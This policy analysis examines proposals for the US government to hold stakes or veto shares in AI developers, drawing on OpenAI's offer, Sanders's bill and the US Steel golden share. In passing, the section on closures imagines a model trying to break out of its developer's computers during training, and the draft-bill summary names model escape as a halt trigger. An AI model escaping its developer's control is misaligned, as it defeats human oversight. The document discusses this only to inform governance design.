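Trump confirmed on 5 June that officials were discussing stakes in AI companies. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the companies. He didn't say how large the stakes would be, who would vote the shares or whether companies could refuse. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had attacked the idea that morning, writing that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

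In an interview published on 1 October, Trump was still vague about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He rejected nationalising the leading AI labs in the same interview (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). On 23 November he said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but was worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading.

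### OpenAI's offer of about 5 percent

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper, to invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been discussing the idea with officials for some time. Around the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the stake OpenAI would give the government was 5%. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* says that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would have to give similar stakes. It also says that one model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. The shares could also go into Trump accounts, the government-backed savings accounts for children.

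OpenAI hasn't published terms, so it isn't clear whether the shares would carry votes. If they did, a 5% stake would be too small to block anything other shareholders wanted. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* pointed out that the stake would have a less direct effect by giving the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit OpenAI's releases. Delaying a release to protect the public might lower the value of the government's shares.

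The report appeared while OpenAI was waiting for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely, which made some investors suspicious. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour. That may be part of the explanation, but the dispute over GPT-5.6 can't have been the original reason, because CNBC reported that the talks had begun more than a year before June.

The government can't simply accept the shares. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical paper from a centre-right think tank, says Congress would have to create the fund, give an agency authority to hold the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the money. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that an executive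 order can't create one. The administration could look for a way around Congress, as it has with other companies, but Title III and the CHIPS Act are designed for paying companies to produce things, so they are poorly suited to accepting donated shares.

### Sanders's bill for half of each company

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, published the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would make companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI pay a tax in newly issued shares of their own. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 to the government. The government would then own half the company, and a founder who had held 60 of the original shares would fall to 30% and lose control. The tax would apply to every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep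 control through a special class with extra votes.

The bill reaches far beyond OpenAI and Anthropic because it also covers datacentres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI work.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, limits each party to four members and reserves seats for representatives of labour, privacy, public safety, AI safety and fund management.

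Half the votes would let the commission block anything that needs a majority, though it couldn't pass anything without support from another shareholder. But shareholders usually vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, and managers can release a new model without asking them, so the commission would have to influence releases through the board. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on the board. If the government's directors all opposed a release, the vote would end in a tie and the proposal would normally fail, but they could block only decisions that reached the board.

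According to the American Action Forum, these directors would differ from ordinary ones because they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety and the commission's other goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The think tank also objects that one commission would be represented on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how those companies compete, but this ban would be hard to enforce if the commission asked every developer to delay the same kind of model. This is a serious problem for competition, although someone worried about a race between developers might see it as the bill's main advantage.

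The fund's promised income is less secure than its votes. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable.

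Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the government's existing stakes.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic stayed out of the talks about shares. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out". A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that it had still not discussed a stake with the White House. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in two courts at the time, which probably made a partnership less attractive.

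Anthropic doesn't oppose public ownership in principle. One of its policy papers included options for national wealth funds with stakes in AI and for investment accounts that would favour people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Such taxes would give the public money from AI without giving the government voting shares.

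### No published terms for a true veto share

Nobody appears to have published a named proposal for a true veto share in an AI developer. Trump and OpenAI have talked about income rather than a veto. Sanders wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no", but he would give it half the votes and seats on the board instead of a veto share.

The terms of the MP Materials and Intel deals are public because listed companies must disclose major agreements to investors. A privately held AI developer could agree to consent rights like the Pentagon's in MP Materials without announcing them, so the lack of published terms doesn't prove that officials have never asked for a veto.

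## What a veto share would add to the existing powers

The share the government already holds in US Steel is the best guide to how a veto share in an AI developer might work. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the charter's list of ten things the company can't do without the government's written consent. Some have little to do with keeping plants open. US Steel needs consent to cut base salaries before June 2030 or to let its average spot price fall more than 15% below an industry index over six months. It also needs consent to make a material purchase of an American competitor or to amend the charter. Any listed action it takes without consent is void.

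None of the ten items lets the president block a new product, because nobody worries much about a new grade of steel. An AI developer's list would have to be different. Suppose an American company with mostly American owners has issued a share that requires the president's consent to:

- sell control of the company
- release a new flagship model
- change its rules on government use
- move model weights or datacentres abroad
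- merge with a competitor or amend its charter
- withdraw a major product or stop a large training run.

Existing law covers these decisions very unevenly.

| Decision | Main existing power | Finding needed | Time in the cases | Review | What the share would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling control to a foreign buyer | Section 721 | Credible evidence of a threat, and no other adequate law | 295 days to Biden's block on US Steel; 67 days for Trump's new review | Fair procedure, but not the president's findings | Speed and convenience |
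| Releasing a model officials think dangerous | Export-control order | A national security risk | Hours | Constitutional claims, or a clear breach of the statute | Power over purely domestic releases |
| Refusing a military use | Supply-chain-risk designation; possibly Title I | Written necessity for a designation; "necessary or appropriate" for Title I | Four days to sign the designation | Courts took about six months on the designation; they could pause a Title I order within days | Almost nothing, unless the list includes duties to act |
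| Moving weights or datacentres abroad | Export controls; IEEPA | A security risk, or a declared foreign emergency | Hours for the Anthropic order; 43 days for the TikTok list | Narrow for export controls, wider for agency rules under IEEPA | Power over where the company builds |
| Merging with a US rival or rewriting the charter | Antitrust law for the merger; no emergency power for either | Likely harm to competition | No case | A court decides on the merger | A veto over both, with no finding |
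| Closing a product or halting training | Title I, at a stretch | "Necessary or appropriate" | No case under Title I; about two weeks at Granite City, with a share | A court could pause a Title I order within days | Power to keep existing work going |

### Foreign buyers and moves abroad

Section 721 already gives the president a veto over a sale to a foreign buyer. He must find that there is credible evidence of a threat and that no other law except IEEPA gives him an adequate way to deal with it. Trump affirmed both findings in *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, the White House order that let Nippon go ahead. In an analysis of the Nippon case, Abdelhady argues that these requirements reinforce the law's national security boundaries. But the government still gained a say over steelworkers' pay, which suggests the boundaries are loose.

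Congress exempted the president's findings from judicial review, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and give the company a chance to rebut that evidence.

For foreign takeovers, a veto share would mostly make an existing power easier to use, because the president could block a deal without needing evidence, following the required procedure or waiting for a review. In the US Steel case, CFIUS received notice of the deal on 14 March 2024 and Biden blocked it almost ten months later, on 3 January 2025. But such a delay does the government little harm, because a buyer who completes a purchase before the review ends risks an order to undo it.

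A veto share would add more if the developer wanted to move its operations abroad. Export controls apply most clearly to the model weights, and the government can also refuse licences for advanced chips bound for some countries. Under IEEPA, it could block a datacentre deal with a foreign landlord or power company, but only in response to a declared foreign threat, and it would be hard to describe a new datacentre in Norway as one. A veto over investment abroad would let the president insist that the company build in Texas instead.

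Foreign-owned companies already accept similar limits. Heifetz's *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* lists vetoes over moving facilities overseas among the conditions CFIUS commonly imposes. A veto share would extend such limits to a developer with no foreign owner.

### Releasing a dangerous model

Officials kept Fable 5 off the market in June without owning a share, but the same kind of order might not stop a release limited to Americans. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to restrict frontier models at the source, whether by banning open weights or limiting customers' access.

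A government could try to get around that by taking developers' computers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that officials could use the DPA to monopolise the computing power that large training runs need, effectively banning private ones. The paper adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It would also be a blunt way to stop one dangerous model, since every other developer would lose its computers too.

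A veto over releases would solve the domestic problem, because the developer would need the president's consent whoever its customers were. But "release" would be hard to define. If the veto covered only new models, Lutnick couldn't have used it against Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when he acted. A veto over every change to a model would require the developer to get the president's permission even to fix a bug. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's reporting order, would be easier to apply but would miss a smaller model with a dangerous skill.

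Voiding an unauthorised act also works badly for software. A merger exists only as a legal arrangement, so a court can treat it as if it never happened. If a developer publishes its weights without consent and thousands of people download them, declaring the release void won't get the copies back. The government would have to learn of the plan beforehand and ask a court to stop it.

### Refusing a military use

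Unlike Title I, which can compel production within its disputed limits, a veto can't by itself make a company produce anything. An ordinary veto share would therefore have been nearly useless to Hegseth in February.

A veto can be drafted to work more like a command. Under US Steel's charter, the company needs consent to "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, so by default it must follow them. An AI developer's charter could likewise require the president's consent before the company refuses a lawful military request. Such a clause would have given Hegseth the contractual freedom he wanted.

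Such a clause would in effect be a supply contract written into the company's charter, and the government can seek a supply contract more directly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable government rights to use AI products. A developer can avoid those standards by not selling to the government, but it couldn't avoid the charter clause that way.

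The holder could also use the veto to bargain. If the developer wanted to merge with a rival, the president could withhold consent until it dropped its limits on surveillance or weapons. The share would then give him influence over decisions the veto didn't cover, although the company could keep its limits by giving up the merger.

Enforcing a duty to act is harder than blocking a deal. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, asks how the government would make Nippon invest the promised billions if the steel market weakened, and finds its enforcement options "relatively weak". The same problem would arise if an AI developer ran out of money, because the president could refuse to let it stop a training run, but the developer would still be unable to pay for the electricity.

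### Mergers, charters and closures

The share would add most to the government's power over the company's internal affairs. To block a merger between two American developers today, antitrust officials would have to persuade a court that it was likely to reduce competition substantially. A national security concern wouldn't be enough, and CFIUS and IEEPA wouldn't apply if no foreigner had an interest in the deal. With a veto share, the president could block the merger even if his only reason was that he disliked the new chief executive.

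No emergency power clearly covers changes to a company's charter, which directors and shareholders normally decide under state law. Control over these changes matters more at an AI developer than at most companies if its charter protects a safety mission or limits investors' control. A president with a veto could stop investors from deleting those protections, but could also stop the company from adding a ban on weapons work. The company also couldn't remove the veto from its charter without the president's consent.

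It is less clear whether the government could already stop a developer from closing a product. The Pentagon could place a rated order for a model that the developer was about to retire. Once the developer had stopped offering the model, however, it could reject the order on the grounds that it no longer performed that service, and Commerce would have to override the rejection for the order to stand. An order concerning a half-finished training run would be even further from anything the government has ordered under Title I.

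US Steel's charter bars the company from closing, idling or selling Granite City before 18 June 2027, or its other production sites before 18 June 2035. Fixed dates suit steel mills better than AI models, which developers replace much more often. A clause requiring developers to keep every model running for ten years would be expensive and pointless.

A veto over halting training could also be dangerous. If a developer discovers halfway through a run that its model is trying to break out of the company's computers, it should stop the run at once, without waiting for the government's consent. US Steel's charter makes exceptions for temporary stoppages and for events beyond the company's control. A veto share in an AI developer would need a clear safety exception that the developer could use without first having to convince the government of how serious the danger was.

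California is considering the opposite power. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed letting the state order developers to shut down models that pose an imminent catastrophic threat. Developers' shutdown plans would have to include stopping training, and an order would stay in force while a company appealed. If the legislature adopts the proposal, California could order a developer to stop while the federal government refused to let it. The developer's charter wouldn't excuse it from obeying a valid state law, but an emergency would be a bad time to settle that question.

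### The case that a veto share is redundant

Heifetz, a former national security official, comes closest to arguing that the share adds nothing. He calls the "golden share" label one of the deal's "optical magic beans", meant to make a Japanese takeover look like a partnership with the government. He thinks most of the security conditions were standard for CFIUS, and that Trump's personal control added little because CFIUS reports to the president, who can exercise the committee's rights under any agreement.

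According to Mondaq's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, US Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition*, it was already "not uncommon" for the government to demand vetoes over certain operational matters, although the golden share in US Steel was a significant departure. Nippon had also offered the government a lot before Trump got involved. In September 2024 it proposed a US Steel board with an American majority, including three independent American directors, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors*.

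But Heifetz is describing a company with a foreign buyer. His argument shows that the government could have obtained similar rights at US Steel through an ordinary CFIUS agreement, and CFIUS can't demand an agreement from a developer that no foreigner is buying into. He also considers several of the economic conditions unprecedented, such as the one protecting salaries, so even at US Steel the government got more than its usual terms.

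The redundancy argument is stronger when it rests on what officials can already do to AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has claimed that the executive has a wide range of tools and said it would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The Super Intelligence Force is looking for more such tools, and its tasks include considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

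Cato objects to this latitude, but its description supports the view that a president doesn't need a veto share to stop a release. He may not need one to stop a merger either, because a developer that depends on the Commerce Department for export licences might drop a deal the commerce secretary disliked, even though export law has nothing to do with mergers.

That kind of pressure works only as long as the company gives in. A developer that went ahead with a domestic merger could argue in court that the government had no legal ground to stop it, and would probably be right. A veto share would remove that argument. Existing powers are therefore almost enough for foreign sales and most model releases, but they don't cover mergers, charters or closures unless officials misuse them.

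### How much legal doubt the share would remove

Bauerle Danzman thinks the government's share in US Steel gives it "an extraordinary amount of control", even though the share involves no public investment or right to dividends. The Harvard note supports that control and describes two advantages of a veto share over an ordinary CFIUS agreement. One is flexibility, because an ordinary agreement might ban foreign datacentres outright, whereas a company subject to a veto share can propose one and try to persuade the government to allow it.

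The other supposed advantage, that the share makes the company act loyally towards the government as a shareholder, seems overstated. Directors ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and a right to refuse consent doesn't oblige them to pursue the holder's policies. The government's right to appoint a director is probably more useful, because a director can hear about a merger or closure while the government still has time to block it. Trump has used this right at US Steel, according to a presidential letter that also put a Commerce official, William Kimmitt, in charge of exercising the share's powers.

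A veto share in an AI developer is attractive because it could replace uncertain readings of old statutes, such as whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export, with a written list of what the government can veto. LawAI concluded in 2024 that a robust system for licensing advanced models would almost certainly require new legislation. A developer that agreed to a veto over releases would give the government part of that system without an act of Congress.

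A veto share would still raise legal doubt, but about how the government acquired the power rather than about each use of it. According to the Harvard note, the government's share in US Steel is legally solid largely because Congress expressly lets CFIUS negotiate or impose conditions on foreign deals. The government would need some other authority to take a share in a domestic developer, and it has no obvious one. If a company issued the share to get an export-control order lifted, the government would have used a temporary power of doubtful legality to gain a permanent one on much firmer legal ground.

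Free speech is another difficulty. The government generally can't make someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. The Harvard note found no such problem at US Steel, because the listed decisions concerned things like plants and investment. An AI developer could argue that choosing what its model will discuss, or when to publish it, is protected expression. That argument probably wouldn't defeat a veto over the location of its headquarters, but it might defeat a veto over releases, especially if a president used the veto against models he considered politically biased.

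R Street, a think tank that opposes government stakes in AI companies, warns that the normal checks on political interference stop working when a government is both regulator and shareholder. Its main example is Renault, where the French government blocked a shareholder resolution in 2015 by temporarily raising its stake from 15% to almost 20%. R Street calls this the "golden share trap", but France used ordinary voting shares and had to spend about $1.3 billion on more of them. A golden share would have let it block the resolution without spending anything, provided the resolution was on the list of decisions that required its consent.

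Bauerle Danzman points out that a golden share lowers a company's value to other investors by reducing their control, and that widespread use of golden shares would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. That would hurt AI developers, which need to raise a great deal. Existing shareholders would therefore have good reason to resist a golden share, unless the alternative was worse.

The terms also determine who can refuse. Under US Steel's charter, Trump personally holds the right while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it at any other time (Spotlight PA, 2025). The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", which contradicts the charter. The difference may be small in practice, since a later president could tell the two departments what to do. But an AI developer negotiating a share should care whether consent depends on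 one politician or on officials with some expertise.

### Whether a closed list could limit the government

A veto share could, in theory, protect a developer. If the government could veto only eight listed decisions and had no other way to interfere, the company would know that it controlled all its other decisions. It could raise money and plan releases without worrying that an official might invoke another Cold War statute to intervene.

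Nobody appears to have proposed a veto share for this purpose. The closest thing is a draft bill from Anthropic, which would define narrowly when the government can stop an AI model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes its conditions:

- The model must pose an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people.
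- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and federal judges in Washington would decide.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold. If the same test had applied in June, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the Fable 5 jailbreak threatened damage on that scale, while Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same thing. The government might well have lost. Still, the bill would let officials stop a purely domestic release, which they don't clearly have the power to do today, in exchange for limits on when they can use that power. Unlike any golden share, it would also require a judge's approval first.

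The main objection to using a veto share as a limit is that the president would still have the DPA, IEEPA, export controls and the government's purchasing power. Even after he consented to a release, Commerce could bar foreigners from using the model. The government could also penalise the same conduct under several laws and use the veto to add pressure. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts procurement dependence, export controls and national security vetoes as parts of a nationalisation that has already begun. That stretches the meaning of "nationalisation", but Kalash is right that the powers work in combination.

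US Steel's experience supports the objection. The company accepted a perpetual government veto through the golden share. In the order that cleared the way for that share, Trump still reserved the authority to issue further orders about the company if he judged them necessary for national security.

A developer could ask for such a promise in the share agreement. The promise would have some value if the government wanted the deal badly enough, but courts are reluctant to read a contract as surrendering the government's sovereign powers. An official also can't sign away authority that Congress gave the president. Even if a court found a breach, the developer might get only damages, long after the launch it had hoped to protect.

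Only Congress could make the list reliably closed. It would have to pass a law saying that the veto replaces the government's power under export law, the DPA and IEEPA to block the listed decisions. It would also have to decide how to handle foreign threats and genuine emergencies, and a broad exception for either would restore most of the old powers. If Congress were willing to pass that law, it could instead limit the existing powers directly, as H.R. 7688 would limit the priorities power, without giving the president a share.

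## Whether a standing veto makes intervention more routine and less visible

A veto share would leave the president's existing powers in place and add one that is easier to use than most of them. Officials might then intervene in smaller matters because intervening would be so easy. The public might also hear about fewer interventions, because companies would give in privately. There is more evidence that intervention would become less visible than that it would become more routine, since presidents already use emergency powers very often.

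### Why a cheap veto would change behaviour

To use an emergency power, officials usually have to write a finding, fit the order to a statute and prepare for a lawsuit, and they may have to defend their reasons in public. This gives them some reason to save the power for matters they care strongly about. The holder of a veto share can refuse consent without doing any of this, and can use the veto again later.

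If a developer needs the president's consent to merge with a rival, it makes sense for its chief executive to call the White House before negotiating for months. If an official there sounds doubtful, the company may drop the idea, which leaves no refusal for anyone to publish or challenge.

Suppose a developer makes 100 big decisions a year, and officials would like to change 30 of them. With only emergency powers, they might think just three were worth the trouble of issuing an order. With a veto covering all 30, they could refuse every one. But if the developer's managers anticipate 25 of the refusals and change their plans beforehand, officials will formally refuse only five. The government will have changed 30 decisions instead of three, while its formal acts will have risen only from three to five. If the managers anticipate every refusal, there will be no formal acts at all. Counting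 vetoes is therefore a poor way to measure a veto's influence.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this effect the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937, and returned to it in *Man and His Government* (1963). People adjust to what they expect a powerful person to do, so that person often gets his way without acting. In *Constitutional Government and Democracy*, Friedrich distinguished power as a possession from power as a relationship, and thought that real situations contain both. A veto share is a possession, and anyone with a copy of the charter can read its terms. Its effect depends on the relationship, including what managers think the president wants and how far they will go to avoid a refusal.

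The influence of an unused veto is hard to measure. If a president hasn't used his veto for five years, the company may have cleared every plan with him first, or he may have had no interest in its plans. Political scientists who studied issues that never reached a decision faced a similar objection, that nobody can establish a non-event. An investigator could still look for plans that directors abandoned after talking to government officials, or check whether the company became more cautious about decisions on the veto list than about others. But that takes access to internal records, which voters and journalists rarely have.

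Baker's argument that a power can have an effect without being used also applies to the Defense Production Act. The effect should be stronger for veto shares, though, because the threat is easier to believe. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth in February partly because the legal case for an order was doubtful. US Steel had less reason to think Lutnick was bluffing about Granite City, since Trump could refuse consent simply by saying so.

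The effect is limited because a veto covers only the decisions on its list, and managers who can't guess what the holder wants will have to ask. If the charter requires consent for every listed decision, the company must ask even when nobody objects. A veto share could therefore produce more paperwork than an emergency power, although nobody would have to publish it.

### Emergency powers are already routine

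By one count, intervention is already extremely common, contrary to the assumption behind the worry that a standing veto would make it more routine. *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts more than 2.5 million rated orders in the seven fiscal years from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 360,000 a year.

Most of these orders are hardly interventions. The Defense Department placed 84% of them, because it puts a rating on all its procurement contracts. A rating makes a difference only when a company can't meet all its delivery dates. Over the same seven years, the government issued just one allocation order, in April 2020, to stop companies from hoarding or exporting medical supplies. Health officials used it to make two companies sell them imported face masks.

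The government issues ratings routinely but very rarely uses allocation orders, which are more severe. A veto over an AI developer's releases or mergers would be closer in severity to an allocation order than to a rating. If a president used such a veto on a single developer even once a year, that would be more often than the government used the allocations power on the whole economy.

Declared emergencies are routine in a different way, because few of them end. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, according to Little's History.com article. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It requires the president to give public notice of an emergency, and each one ends after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

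But presidents can renew an emergency, and they usually do. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that at least 45 were in force on 24 June 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and 24 of the 45 had lasted more than ten years. The annual renewal deadline seems to be a formality. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it is still in force.

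Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners and have little effect on a typical American company. But Trump has also used emergencies heavily in domestic policy. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counted executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency but don't rely on IEEPA. Trump issued roughly as many of these in the first year of his second term as any other president since 2000 issued in their whole presidency. Searching for the word "emergency" is a crude method, and Diamond works for an environmental law group that opposes many of the orders. Still, Diamond points out that the method also misses some actions, such as those agencies take on the president's instructions.

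Complaints about this also come from the right. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) blames recent administrations of both parties and says Congress never meant the 1976 Act to be a standing authorisation to govern by decree.

Trump's energy policy shows how far one finding can stretch. On his first day back in office, he declared a national energy emergency. Diamond points out that this was all he needed to waive the usual limits on Title III spending. After his energy determinations of April 2026, officials used the Defense Production Act to offer money for a series of projects, which Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes:

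- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California
- up to $50 million to expand transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

These announcements total as much as $592 million, from a $1 billion fund that Congress created without written instructions on which projects to support. Several came in October, in places with competitive midterm races, and Republican candidates attended some of them. Trump also promised $150 million under the Defense Production Act to increase petrol and diesel production. The country already produces more of both than it uses, and experts told CBS News that the money would do little to lower prices (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

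These were subsidies that no company had to accept, so they are weak evidence of how often presidents would compel an AI developer to act. But they show that officials will use an emergency law for ordinary policy once the finding becomes easy enough to make. No law defines an emergency, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, and the president doesn't need Congress's approval to declare one. A veto that requires no finding is therefore not much easier to use than a power the president can invoke by declaring an emergency.

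### What a published finding is worth

Even a poor finding gives opponents something to attack. Trump's declaration said the country didn't produce enough energy, so Diamond could point out that the administration was also trying to stop wind power, and that its hostility had contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new capacity. Critics can't expose a contradiction like that if the president gives no reason. If he used a veto share in a power company to keep a coal plant open, he wouldn't have to claim a shortage.

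Publication also gives companies a chance to sue. The importers who defeated the tariffs could challenge a published order and the emergency declarations behind it.

These advantages depend on which emergency power the president chooses, because some can be used almost entirely in private. In June, Commerce did not publish its letter to Anthropic, and the White House's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 had no legal form. A veto share would make intervention less visible if it replaced an order under IEEPA, which the president has to report to Congress. It would change little if it replaced a private letter, and it might even make intervention more visible if the charter required the government to answer in writing.

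Congress has let its oversight of the Defense Production Act weaken. It originally had a joint committee devoted to the Act, but the committee stopped operating in 1977, and in 1992 Congress repealed the provision that created it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. Agencies still report to Congress on their use of rated orders, in documents such as *The Defense Production Act Committee* from FEMA, the disaster agency that coordinates the Act's use.

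FEMA officials told GAO that agencies generally don't know whether a rated order made a company delay other customers' orders, so reports like these leave out the most important effect. The total number of rated orders is also uncertain, because the Defense Department estimated its share from the number of contracts it awards. A yearly count of vetoes would likewise show how often officials used the power but not what effect it had, and it would miss any plans that managers dropped before officials could veto them.

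### How often Britain used its golden shares

Britain offers a longer record than the single American case. By November 1998, its governments had issued 51 golden shares in privatised companies and still held 20 (Hansard, 1998). The powers were fairly narrow. A Treasury minister said the government kept the shares only where it needed limited powers over a company's future ownership, control or conduct (Hansard, 1996). One common clause capped any one investor's stake in the company.

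In February 2000 Vince Cable, an opposition MP, asked how often ministers had used each share in the past year. In an answer printed in Hansard (2000), the Treasury minister Stephen Timms listed 25 companies and said he believed there had been only three cases. In each case, the company had asked for consent to restructure and a minister had given it. At that rate, each share would be used about once every eight years on average. Timms added that none of the shares let ministers intervene in a company's day-to-day running.

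The three known uses of the shares, all approvals, are weaker evidence than they seem that a standing veto need not become routine. According to The Independent, the shares' main purpose was to keep out buyers the government didn't want, chiefly foreign ones, and an investor who expected a refusal had little reason to bid. If the shares worked as intended, their largest effect was on takeovers that nobody attempted, which Timms could not have counted.

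The British government also kept poor track of its golden shares. Timms said he had not had time to establish whether his three cases were the only ones. When the European Commission began to challenge golden shares, the Treasury at first had trouble remembering how many it still held, and The Independent put the number at 14. The government later gave the House of Lords a list of the shares it had given up and warned that it might be incomplete (Hansard). Some of these answers may have counted different things, but an MP who wanted to know how ministers used their vetoes would have struggled even to find out which vetoes existed.

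British companies also had to guess how ministers would decide. In 1995 the government said it was "not possible to define in advance" when it would use its rights (Hansard (1995)). Ministers may have wanted flexibility, but vague grounds for refusal make companies hold back more, because a cautious manager will avoid anything that might provoke a refusal.

Research on other countries doesn't settle this question. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies*, a study by an economics consultancy, found only limited direct evidence on how such rights affect companies. The British record therefore shows that formal use of these rights can be rare, but not whether the government also rarely used them to influence companies informally.

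### Whether the stock market would expose a veto

A veto share in a listed company might be more visible than an emergency order. American securities rules require listed companies to report certain events, including major agreements and changes to the charter, within four business days, so investors would learn the terms of the veto. If the president blocked a merger after the company had signed the agreement, the company would normally have to report that the agreement had ended, and shareholders who lost money would want to know why.

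This argument works for decisions that have become public, but companies react to an expected veto before that point. A company generally doesn't have to announce a merger it considered and abandoned. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements, and must show that the silence made something the company said misleading. A developer could warn investors every year that the government's veto might limit its deals, much as Intel did about the government's stake, without ever naming a deal the veto had stopped.

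The only recent American example also lacks this protection. Nippon bought all of US Steel's ordinary shares, so they no longer trade in New York, and the public learned about Granite City from the press. An unlisted AI developer would have even less to disclose.

### Why one European veto survived in court

On 4 June 2002 the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether three governments' powers over privatised companies interfered unlawfully with the free movement of capital, meaning the right of investors in one EU country to buy companies in another. It upheld Belgium's powers and rejected Portugal's and France's. American courts don't apply this law, but the rulings show why the court found one veto more acceptable than the others.

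Belgium held golden shares in the gas company Distrigaz and in a company that owned gas pipelines. The companies had to tell the energy minister before selling strategic assets such as pipelines. The minister then had 21 days to object, and could do so only if the sale would harm the country's energy interests. Government representatives on the companies' boards could also ask the minister, within even shorter deadlines, to cancel management decisions that conflicted with energy policy.

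The court accepted that protecting gas supplies in a crisis was a good enough reason to limit investors' freedom. It then looked at how the veto worked:

- The company did not need approval in advance. It could go ahead unless the minister objected in time.
- The veto covered specific assets and decisions, and the minister could use it only to protect energy policy.
- The minister had to give formal reasons, and the company could challenge them in court.

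Portugal, by contrast, required investors to get the finance minister's permission before buying more than 10% of certain privatised companies, and another law allowed limits on foreign ownership. The court rejected the limits as discriminatory. Portugal defended the permission requirement on economic grounds, such as choosing strategic partners and strengthening competition, but the court held that grounds like these can't justify restricting investment.

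The judgment also held that any system of advance permission must use objective criteria that companies know beforehand, and that anyone it affects must be able to go to court. France required a minister's approval for large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and its rules failed the first requirement because they gave investors no indication of when the minister would refuse.

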